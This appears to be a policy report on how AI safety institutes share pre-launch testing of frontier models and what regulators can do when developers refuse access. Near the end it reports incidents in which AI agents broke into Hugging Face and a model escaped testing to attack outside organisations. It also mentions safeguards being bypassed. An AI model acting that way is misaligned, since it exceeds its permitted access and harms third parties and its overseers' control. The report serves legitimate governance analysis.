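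The second test, of OpenAI's o1, shows how hard such results are to combine, because the American and British institutes' figures differed on whether o1 outperformed older models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges the American institute used, compared with 35% for the best older model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. o1 solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level challenges in that set, compared with 46% for the best older model.

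Neither gap means much by itself. Ten percentage points on 40 challenges is four challenges, and NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error. The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using software tools, so they added workarounds. NIST concluded that o1 was roughly level with the older models except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of them could. A government that saw only one institute's figures could easily have reached a different conclusion.

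The Network has run three joint exercises, mainly to improve methods. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, held in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, which Meta had already released, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages.

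Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu.

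The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The Network published its results in July 2025 and the full report in January 2026. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes divided the work by risk area, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading on cyber. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) describes the AI Office's part in the cyber tests, which it ran with the UK and Australia.

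In the fraud and leakage tests, the two models acted safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The best results for any combination of model and risk were around 60–70%, compared with about 99% in the second exercise, where models only had to hold a conversation. The models and tasks differed between the exercises, but Seah and colleagues think the drop may point to a greater safety problem with agents.

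More recent joint work has been smaller. The Singapore institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists a joint evaluation with South Korea of whether agents leak data during routine office work and a 2026 challenge in which people from 14 countries looked for leaks in AI apps. AISI and the US government both worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June 2026, but Anthropic did not say whether they coordinated.

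The two British-American tests of 2024 are the only clear examples of institutes jointly publishing results on an unreleased model. The United States, home to most of the developers, is not listed among the participants in the Network's second and third exercises. The Network has therefore shown that nine of its members can divide up a test, but not that they can do so in three weeks with an unreleased model.

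### How much the method changed the scores

In the pilot, three institutes gave the same mathematics benchmark to the same model and got scores of 89.9%, 94.8% and 96.4%. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that their software read the model's answers differently and set different limits on how much it could write. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

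A larger gap, on reading comprehension, came from deliberate choices. The American institute let the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions, and scored 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3. An average of the three scores would mostly reflect how much effort each team made. For a dangerous ability, the highest properly checked score is usually the most informative, because it is closest to what a determined attacker could achieve.

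The third exercise measured the effects of more of these choices. The cyber teams used two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench, with 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, with 79 tasks that proved much easier. One model solved about 68% of Intercode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks. Changing the instructions or removing one of the model's tools had no significant overall effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's performance but not the other's.

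Some of these findings could save time. Running each task more than five times did little to reduce the uncertainty, and allowing more than about a million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) hardly improved the success rate. But institutes with three weeks should be careful about relying on these findings, because the exercise used older models that often repeated themselves when stuck. A newer model might make better use of a larger token budget.

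Scoring was also unreliable. The teams had other models grade the agents' behaviour in the fraud and leakage tests, and these judges disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. They were usually too lenient. In the cyber tests, a keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file the model had to open, which alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A low score can therefore result from a faulty test, so someone has to read a sample of the failures before anyone calls the model harmless.

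The Network's members have started to agree on how to do such tests. At a meeting CAISI hosted in San Diego in December 2025, they reached a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, according to NIST (2026). AISI has published the Network's best-practice document. Qiao and colleagues also want coordinated evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence".

A college could avoid most of the problems that arose in the joint exercises by agreeing on a one-page plan before access begins. The plan should fix the tasks, number of attempts, text limits, tools and scoring rules, and require everyone to report failed tests as well. The pilot's participants suggested something similar. Each result should state the exact model version and include a few randomly chosen transcripts, so that others can see what the score is based on. Members that are not allowed to read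 full results would get only the scores and settings.

### When to test the same thing twice

Two institutes can check a measurement by repeating the same test in the same way, as the pilot did when it corrected Singapore's score. They are more likely to find a given kind of flaw, though, if they look for it with different methods.

Suppose each tester finds a given flaw with a probability of 0.6. The chance that at least one of *n* independent testers finds it is

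P = 1 − 0.4^n

This gives 0.84 for two testers and 0.94 for three. The second tester adds 24 percentage points, the third adds just under 10, and the fifth adds only 1.5.

Testers who share methods tend to miss the same flaws. If each of two testers has a 40% chance of missing a flaw, and *r* is the correlation between their results, the chance that both miss it is 0.4² + *r* × 0.6 × 0.4. When *r* is 1, the second tester adds nothing. When *r* is 0.5, the chance that both miss the flaw is 0.28, so the pair finds it 72% of the time, and the second tester adds half as much as an independent one would.

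The institutes are not fully independent of one another, because they share software. Several use AISI's Inspect, and in the third exercise the cyber teams used a version of Cybench that CAISI had built, so a fault in it would have affected all three teams. Shared software makes results easier to compare, so the members should keep using it. They could first run a small common set of tasks to check that their scores agree, then use their own methods for the rest of the time.

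Whether another tester is worth the money depends mostly on how much harm a flaw could do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a flaw that would cause damage of 50 million, and that each test costs 0.6 million. If the developer fixes whatever the testers find, a second independent tester saves 0.1 × 0.24 × 50 million = 1.2 million on average, twice its cost, where 0.24 is the chance that the first tester misses the flaw and the second finds it. A third saves 0.48 million, less than it costs. If the second tester's results have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the second test saves 0.6 million and only breaks even.

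If the potential damage is 5 billion, even the fifth tester would save about 7.7 million. A college should therefore use most of its duplicate testing on the worst outcomes, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on power grids, and accept one tester for lesser harms. It should also duplicate any test whose result decides whether the members advise a delay.

More testers also produce more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a serious flaw, five independent testers have a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The college needs time to check alarms before launch, which is another reason to keep the last three days free.

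### When two institutes disagree

Suppose Avaria's institute reports that the model broke into a practice power network in six of ten attempts, while Belmora's reports no successes in ten. The institutes should have two working days to find out why. They would first confirm that they tested the same version with the same limits, and then exchange code and transcripts. If that doesn't explain the difference, each would run the other's test.

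One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, while Belmora's failures may only show that its set-up did not bring the ability out. But Avaria's successes could be false, for instance if someone left the password in a file the model could read, so a person has to read the transcripts of the successful attempts. Similarly, one method that reliably gets past the safeguards outweighs any number that fail.

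If the two institutes still disagree, a third member, chosen as referee before testing began, should repeat the disputed part. A deadline should apply, as it does to EU joint decisions on banks, but the referee could not impose a result. The members should send the developer both conclusions and the referee's view, and act as if the more serious conclusion were true until they learn otherwise. They should not vote, because three institutes that share a blind spot could outvote the one that found the problem.

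### When the developer changes the model after testing

Developers normally make changes to a model shortly before release. Anthropic gave Apollo one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before launch. Many of these changes are improvements that testers asked for, so banning them would defeat the purpose of early access.

The EU *Code of Practice for GPAI* has a strict rule for models already on the market. If a developer deliberately changes such a model enough to undermine its earlier safety case, it must complete a full new assessment before it offers the changed version. A college with three weeks can't repeat everything after each change. It could match the retest to the change:

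- If the developer changes only a filter or the model's standing instructions, the institutes rerun the safeguard tests.
- If it trains the model further or gives it new tools, they rerun a short set of tasks in every risk area, and the full test in any area where the score has moved.
- If it switches to a substantially more capable model, the testing period starts again.

A short set detects only large changes. Suppose it has 100 tasks and the model solves about half. If the two runs are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a rise of less than about 14 points could be due to chance. Using the same tasks both times makes the comparison more precise. The institutes should also repeat the tasks that matter most, even if the overall score has not changed.

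The developer should give each version a digital fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the model or its filters do, and tell the home institute about every change within one working day. In the last three days, it should make only the fixes that testers have asked for. The college can't enforce these rules under a voluntary arrangement. But it can state in its summary which version it tested and, if the developer released a different one, say so. That would at least stop the developer from presenting an old test as proof that the new version is safe.

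### A serious flaw two days before launch

AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, so testers will almost certainly find flaws late, and most of these can't be a reason to stop a launch. Before testing begins, the members should agree on what counts as a serious flaw. A reasonable definition would be one that someone with modest skill could exploit repeatedly and that could cause deaths or disrupt essential services.

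Suppose Belmora finds such a flaw two days before launch. It should call the developer and the home institute at once, through contacts who answer at night and at weekends. Passing the news through the home institute alone would take longer. Belmora should then send any country in danger the short warning that the confidentiality clauses require. Meanwhile, another institute with the necessary clearance tries to repeat the result.

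The developer should reply in writing within 24 hours. It might delay the launch, fix the flaw, switch off the affected feature, release the model to fewer customers or go ahead as planned. If it offers a fix, Belmora should test the fix against the original attack and variations of it. A limited launch may be a sensible compromise if the developer can still withdraw the model. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the members should advise a delay until they have retested the model.

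The college can only advise. The developer decides whether to launch, unless a government with legal power over it intervenes, as the US government did in June 2026. The AI Office may lack the evidence to act in time, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI* lets a developer acting in good faith deliver its full safety report up to 15 business days after launch if it submits an interim report without delay. An institute in the college that finds a serious flaw should therefore warn the AI Office directly, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

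The members could agree on the following division of responsibility in advance.

| Event | Who tells the developer | Who tells the other members | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | The home institute, in one combined list | The home institute, in the shared summary | The developer decides how to fix it |
| Disagreement between two institutes | The home institute, which sends both conclusions | The two institutes, within each member's access limits | Each institute decides its own conclusion |
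| Change to the model after testing | The developer already knows and must report it | The home institute | The institute leading on each risk area decides what to retest |
| Serious flaw just before launch | The institute that found it, at once | The finder warns countries in danger; the home institute tells the rest | The developer decides whether to launch, unless a government has the power to stop it |

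The combined list spares the developer five sets of overlapping questions, but it also lets the home institute leave things out. If a finding has not reached the developer within one working day, the institute that made it should be free to send it directly. The secretariat should also record the dates of each serious warning and the developer's reply, which it can do without seeing the details. After a few launches, the other members would know which developers act on warnings and which home institutes pass them on late.

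## What a regulator can do when it is left out

Suppose Corvia's institute asks to test a new model before launch, and the developer refuses or never replies. Corvia can respond with anything from a polite letter to a ban on the model. The stronger responses usually have greater downsides for Corvia, and a developer will take a threat seriously only if it expects Corvia to carry it out.

### Asking for reasons, borrowing results and testing late

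Corvia can ask why it was left out, which takes an afternoon's work. It should write to the developer and the home authority separately, because either may have made the decision. A letter alone puts little pressure on them. It has more effect if Corvia promises to publish the reply or report that none came, but that promise is believable only if Corvia can bear the consequences of annoying them both.

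Corvia could also rely on a partner's results. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He did not say whether the offer included results on unreleased models, which AISI may not be free to share under its agreements with developers. A partner's results take little work to obtain, but they cover only what the partner chose to test. Corvia would learn more if it wrote a test based on its own power companies' software and asked AISI to run it. Relying on a partner puts no pressure on the developer, which may prefer this arrangement because fewer people handle the model.

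After release, Corvia can buy access like any other customer. The fees are modest, but people will already be using the model while Corvia tests it. The model's safeguards will be on, and the developer's terms of use may forbid hacking tests, so Corvia may still need permission for the tests it most wants to run. Corvia can credibly promise to test after release because it needs nobody's help to do so. That promise matters to the developer if Corvia's power companies have agreed to wait for the results before switching to the new model.

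### Publishing the findings

An institute can publish its findings on a model it has tested, or disclose that it could not test the model. In May 2024 Greg Clark, who then chaired the House of Commons science committee, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models for testing before deployment, as Wired-Gov reported. Naming a developer takes almost no effort, but the developer may respond by ending whatever cooperation remains. A threat to name a developer is therefore more believable from an institute with no access than from one with some access to lose.

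Naming can also put the blame on the wrong party. If Britain had named Anthropic for withholding Mythos 5.1, but the White House had made the decision, the company would have suffered for obeying its own government. Corvia should therefore publish who refused, if it knows, and what reason they gave.

Published test results are more effective if the institute has a record of being right. A false alarm would damage Corvia's credibility at the next launch too, and even an accurate warning could help attackers if it contained too much detail. Corvia could limit both risks by giving the developer a few days to check the findings before publication and by leaving out the method.

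### Offering skills or turning to a rival

A developer may grant a regulator access because it wants the regulator's help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment. Developers would presumably rather learn of these from AISI than from an attacker. Burnham also offered AISI's help to the companies. The latest British budget put another £500 million into a package covering frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

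Most institutes cannot match that, but a small one can specialise. Corvia could offer testers who speak its languages or engineers who know its power-control systems. This work would take staff time and somewhat reduce the institute's independence, since an institute that mainly helps a developer improve its products may hesitate to criticise them. The offer gives Corvia influence only if the developer cannot easily buy the same work from a private evaluator.

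Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it work on ways to verify claims about AI systems, or to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" on such questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. This work would keep the institute useful during a period without access, though they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

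Corvia might instead turn to a rival developer. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission a cyber model while Anthropic's talks with the EU were stalled, which shows that competition can help. Testing one company's model also gives a rough idea of what a similar model from another company can do. But the rival gains influence over Corvia's policy, and the test would not reveal flaws specific to the model that Corvia could not access.

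A regulator's threat to go to a rival developer is believable if the rival has a comparable model and is free to share it. American developers are all subject to the US government. In September the White House made its request to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so threatening to go to one instead of the other would not have helped AISI.

### Setting conditions on public purchases

Governments can also set conditions as customers. Corvia could announce that its ministries, hospitals and state-owned power companies will buy a new model only after Corvia's institute, or another that Corvia trusts, has tested it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose something similar for Britain. They expect some buyers, especially in critical national infrastructure, to need "sovereign assurance", meaning evaluation by domestic firms that meet a high standard. AISI would help set the requirements, and Britain's national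 accreditation body could certify the firms.

Purchasing rules are legally simpler than a ban, and they protect the places where a failure would do the most harm. However, public bodies may have to use an older or more expensive model for a time. A rule is more believable if it is published before a hospital wants a particular model and a dispute begins. If public bodies make up only a small part of the developer's sales, Corvia may need neighbouring countries or private utilities to adopt the same rule.

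### How bank supervisors used market access

Bank supervisors have used stronger measures when they did not trust a home authority. Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act in December 1991, five months after supervisors closed BCCI. The Act requires a foreign bank to get the Federal Reserve's approval before it opens a branch in the United States. The Federal Reserve must generally find that the bank's home authority supervises the whole group comprehensively, and it can close an existing office if that supervision is inadequate.

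The rule makes the applicant prove its case. It was credible because turning away a newcomer did little harm to American customers, while the newcomer lost access to one of the world's largest markets. It was also strict enough to shut out banks from countries that were still building up their supervision, so in 1996 Congress let the Federal Reserve approve a bank if its home authority was actively working towards the standard. An AI version would let a new model into Corvia only after the home institute had tested it to an agreed standard and sent Corvia a summary. Corvia would need a law that lets it keep a model out, and most countries have no such law.

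In February 2014 the Federal Reserve adopted a rule that made it less reliant on foreign banks' home authorities. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches had to put its American subsidiaries under a single local holding company by July 2016. That company has to meet broadly the same capital requirements as an American bank's holding company, so some of the foreign bank's own money stays in the country to absorb losses there. Foreign banks had borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve during the financial crisis, and Federal Reserve officials doubted that home governments would always rescue an American subsidiary. The drawback is that money held in one country cannot easily cover losses in another. European officials objected to the rule, and the EU later imposed a similar holding-company requirement on large foreign banks.

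A host that cannot see a model's risks could likewise require local protection against them. Corvia might require the developer to carry insurance, or to keep staff on call who can switch off the model's service to a power company within minutes. The comparison with capital, which absorbs losses whatever their cause, is imperfect because a local off-switch does not stop an attacker who uses the model from abroad.

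The third precedent is an emergency measure. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had taken more than £4 billion from about 300,000 British savers through Icesave, an online savings account at its UK branch. Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for overseeing the bank's solvency. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the British government feared that Iceland would protect its own savers and leave British ones unpaid. On 8 October the Treasury froze Landsbanki's assets in the UK under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which also covers threats to the economy.

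The freeze lasted until June 2009 and badly damaged relations with Iceland, where people resented the use of anti-terrorism law. It kept assets within reach, but the British authorities still had to compensate the savers and then wait years to recover the money from the failed bank. After a disaster involving an AI model, a government might well similarly seize a developer's local data centres or bank accounts. The threat is believable once the harm has happened, but an institute cannot credibly make it when a developer refuses a test.

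### What the EU AI Act allows

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers of any institute. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any further information it needs to check compliance | It must state its purpose and set a deadline; the developer is describing its own model |
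| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code | The information from the developer must be insufficient, or the Commission must be investigating a systemic risk in the EU; it must first consult a board of member states |
| 93 | Request that a developer comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk requires a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation |
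| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The breach must be intentional or negligent; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine |

The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access under Article 92 without proving that the model is dangerous. National authorities in the EU have no such powers over general-purpose models, but Article 88 lets market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers where their work requires it. An independent scientific panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a risk, which may prompt an evaluation.

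Using these powers takes the Commission time and skilled staff, and a developer can contest each step. On a plain reading, the powers also do not let the AI Office demand access to a release candidate. The Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Office can demand access on the day the model goes on sale in the EU, and a developer that expects this may prefer to show the model earlier.

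A limited release, like that of Mythos Preview, makes it harder to tell whether a model has been placed on the EU market. Under the Act, this happens when the model is first supplied for use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Lawyers could argue that a developer had placed a restricted model on the market if it gave the model to a single European bank as part of its business.

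Internal use raises a similar problem. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, would exempt a model used purely for internal processes if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to write much of its products' code might struggle to meet the first condition.

### The Commission's first cases

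Two incidents in summer 2026 are testing these limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

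Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies. She said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, and that the first ones went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission may therefore learn a good deal from the replies about who tests models before release, as well as about the two incidents.

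Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any organisations based in the EU.

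Some lawyers think the Act does not apply to these incidents because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission has a reasonable answer in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion covers tests before a model goes on the market, so it would be a weaker defence if the model being tested was already on sale. If the model never reached the market, the lawyers probably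 have the better argument.

If the Commission loses this argument, it will have little power over a laboratory's internal testing but will keep its powers over models on sale. If it wins, developers will have more reason to show their testing arrangements to the AI Office early. A formal investigation could still take many months, which is too slow to settle access to a model that launches in three weeks.

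### Britain's debate about statutory access

The UK has no equivalent powers. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in British law and recommends action on each. The gaps include the lack of statutory powers to access models, the absence of safety evidence before release, and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment.

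These three gaps are related. A right to test a model achieves little if the institute can only report its findings to the developer, and a power to stop a launch is hard to use well without evidence. The committee also proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and wants the government to explain how existing and new laws would work together. It argues that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable, and that voluntary agreements cannot guarantee this.

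The nearest thing to a government reply came 12 days later, when Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs. He set out four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk. He said these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that Byrne (2026), the business committee's chair, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne told him that the principles echoed many of those in the committee's report.

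Burnham announced no statutory right of access. He wants other countries to agree on the principles during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, in a deal he calls the "Manchester Compact". In a letter to Byrne in September, before the committee reported, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Legislation therefore remains possible, but a developer that refuses AISI access today faces no statutory penalty.

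A statute would also change AISI's position. Developers and the White House may have tolerated AISI partly because it does not regulate, and CAISI's official task includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. Parliament could reduce the risk of losing that tolerance by giving a separate regulator the power to demand access, for use only when voluntary cooperation failed. AISI could then keep its working relationships, and developers would know that a refusal might lead to a legal demand.

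### Would developers keep their models away?

Governments hesitate to demand access because developers might respond by withholding their models. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British think tank, offers the best evidence on how often this happens. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

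The dataset covers 375 releases, each counted in two markets, for a total of 750 cases. Of these, 68 were delays or non-releases. The study tentatively attributes 56 of them, about 7.5% of all cases, mainly to regulatory factors. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or an unfinished product.

The objection is therefore right that rules can keep models out, but the details make this less worrying for early access. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data, and image, audio and video models faced more trouble than text models. Removing personal data from a trained model is difficult, while letting testers in for ten days is much simpler, as long as the developer trusts them and does not have to postpone the launch.

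Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on a common index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, but developers in the EU could build on it from the day of its American launch. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

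The British and European data protection laws are similar, yet the EU had more delays. The study attributes this to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. A government that wants early access should say exactly what it will ask for and how long the test will take, because uncertainty may keep a model out of a country even when the rule itself would not.

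GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused a delay. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied for just ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study also cannot show what companies would do if a government demanded an unreleased model as a condition of sale. It covers only four American companies, so it offers little evidence of how Chinese developers would react.

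Companies gave several of the most sensitive models of 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations, so there was no public release to delay. A developer that disliked a country's testing rules could leave out that country's organisations without announcing a withdrawal. The study also notes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

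### When the threat of a ban works

A developer deciding whether to admit Corvia can compare two amounts. One is the cost of granting access, *A*. The other is the chance of a ban, *p*, times the revenue it would lose in the ban, *R*. If money were all that mattered, it would grant access when

A < p × R

Suppose the developer would spend 2 million on staff and computing to support Corvia's test. It also sees a 1% chance of a leak that would cost it 300 million, which adds an expected 3 million, so *A* is 5 million. It earns 400 million a year in Corvia and expects a ban to last three months, so *R* is 100 million. It should grant access if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 5%.

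Small changes to the request can matter more than the size of the threat. If Corvia's findings would save the developer 2 million, the net cost of access falls to 3 million, and the chance of a ban needed to persuade the developer falls to 3%. But a one-week delay to the worldwide launch of a model expected to bring in 4 billion a year would add about 77 million to the cost, so Corvia should fit its test into time the developer has already set aside.

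| Who makes the threat | Cost of access | Revenue at risk | Chance of a ban needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvia | 5 million | 100 million | 5% |
| Corvia, with a week's delay to the launch | 82 million | 100 million | 82% |
| Estoria, a much smaller market | 5 million | 2 million | No threat is large enough |
| Ten countries like Estoria, with one shared test | 5 million | 20 million | 25% |

Estoria cannot force the developer to give it access on its own, because a ban, even if it were certain to follow a refusal, would cost the developer less than the test. Ten such countries could force access together if they accepted a single shared test. If each country asked for its own test, the developer's costs would rise with the number of countries, and they would gain nothing by acting together.

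The developer will also ask whether Corvia would carry out its threat of a ban. Corvia's hospitals and power companies depend on the developer's models. If banning all of them for three months would cost Corvia 300 million, and the untested model would cause expected harm of only 50 million, Corvia would lose by imposing the ban. The developer can make the same calculation, and may put the chance of a ban well below 5%.

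A narrower measure could be more effective. Corvia could let public bodies and power companies keep using the old model but not the new one. If this cost Corvia 15 million and prevented 40 million of the expected harm, Corvia would gain even if the developer never gave it access, so the developer would have reason to believe the threat. If the restriction also cost the developer 20 million in sales, a 50% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 10 million, twice the cost of giving Corvia access.

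Fines have a similar advantage, since the developer pays and users keep the model. For a company with worldwide turnover of 40 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine would be 1.2 billion, so about a 0.4% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of giving the regulator access, if that cost were 5 million. Real fines are usually below the maximum and come years later, so the Commission has less leverage than this calculation implies. Its leverage still does not depend on how much the company earns in the EU, which helps if most of the company's revenue comes from elsewhere.

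### When the home government forbids access

The calculation no longer holds when the home government tells the developer not to admit Corvia, because disobedience could cost the company far more than the Corvian market is worth. Rasser notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the export directive of June 2026 kept Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. A complete shutdown of that length would cost a company earning 40 billion a year about 2 billion. Corvia's ban would cost it 100 million, so the developer would rather accept a certain ban than risk even a 6% chance of such a shutdown.

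Even the EU could not make the developer defy its home government just by threatening a larger financial loss. If the developer earned 8 billion a year in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it 2 billion, about the same as the shutdown. But breaking an export control order may also lead to prosecution, which the developer's managers cannot treat as an ordinary business expense. A ban would then punish the developer for something it had no power to change.

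A request from the home government leaves the EU more room than an order would. If the developer saw a 10% chance that admitting EU testers would lead to an 18-day shutdown, its expected loss would be 200 million. The EU could outweigh that with a threat that the developer thought was more than about 10% likely to be carried out. However, the home government might then turn its request into an order, and the EU's threat would have ended access for everyone who had been relying on informal tolerance.

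Most of the remaining options involve talks between governments. Corvia can ask the home government to set a time limit on its review and offer something in return, such as its own test results or better protection for the model. Britain recovered AISI's access in October 2026 after a minister lobbied Washington, and press accounts mention no threat to the developers. This approach requires few resources, but it works best for a close ally with a strong institute.

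Corvia could also make testing a condition of sale without demanding that the developer break its home country's law. The developer could wait for the American review to end, give Corvia's testers access and then launch in Corvia. Corvia's users would get the model later, and the developer would lose some sales, which would give it its own reason to press the home government for a shorter review. This condition resembles the American law of 1991, and it is credible if the old model is good enough for Corvia to wait for the new one.

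If foreign testers cannot use the model, Corvia can send its test to the home institute. For example, American staff at CAISI could test whether the model can break into Corvia's power-control software and report only whether it succeeded. Corvia would have to trust the answer and reveal something about its systems to a foreign government, which might be acceptable if the two countries are allies but would be reckless if they are rivals.

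Failing that, Corvia has to protect itself without knowing exactly what the model can do. It can assume that the new model is at least as capable as the best one it has tested, fix the flaws that the tested model finds, and keep the new one out of critical systems until it can run its own tests. It can also reduce its dependence on a single foreign supplier, though that takes years. In a July report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited the American restrictions and warned that Britain might be unable to rely on friendly countries for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The British government's £1.1 billion plan for chips, computing power and skills would help the country run its own frontier model, but someone in Britain would still have to train one.
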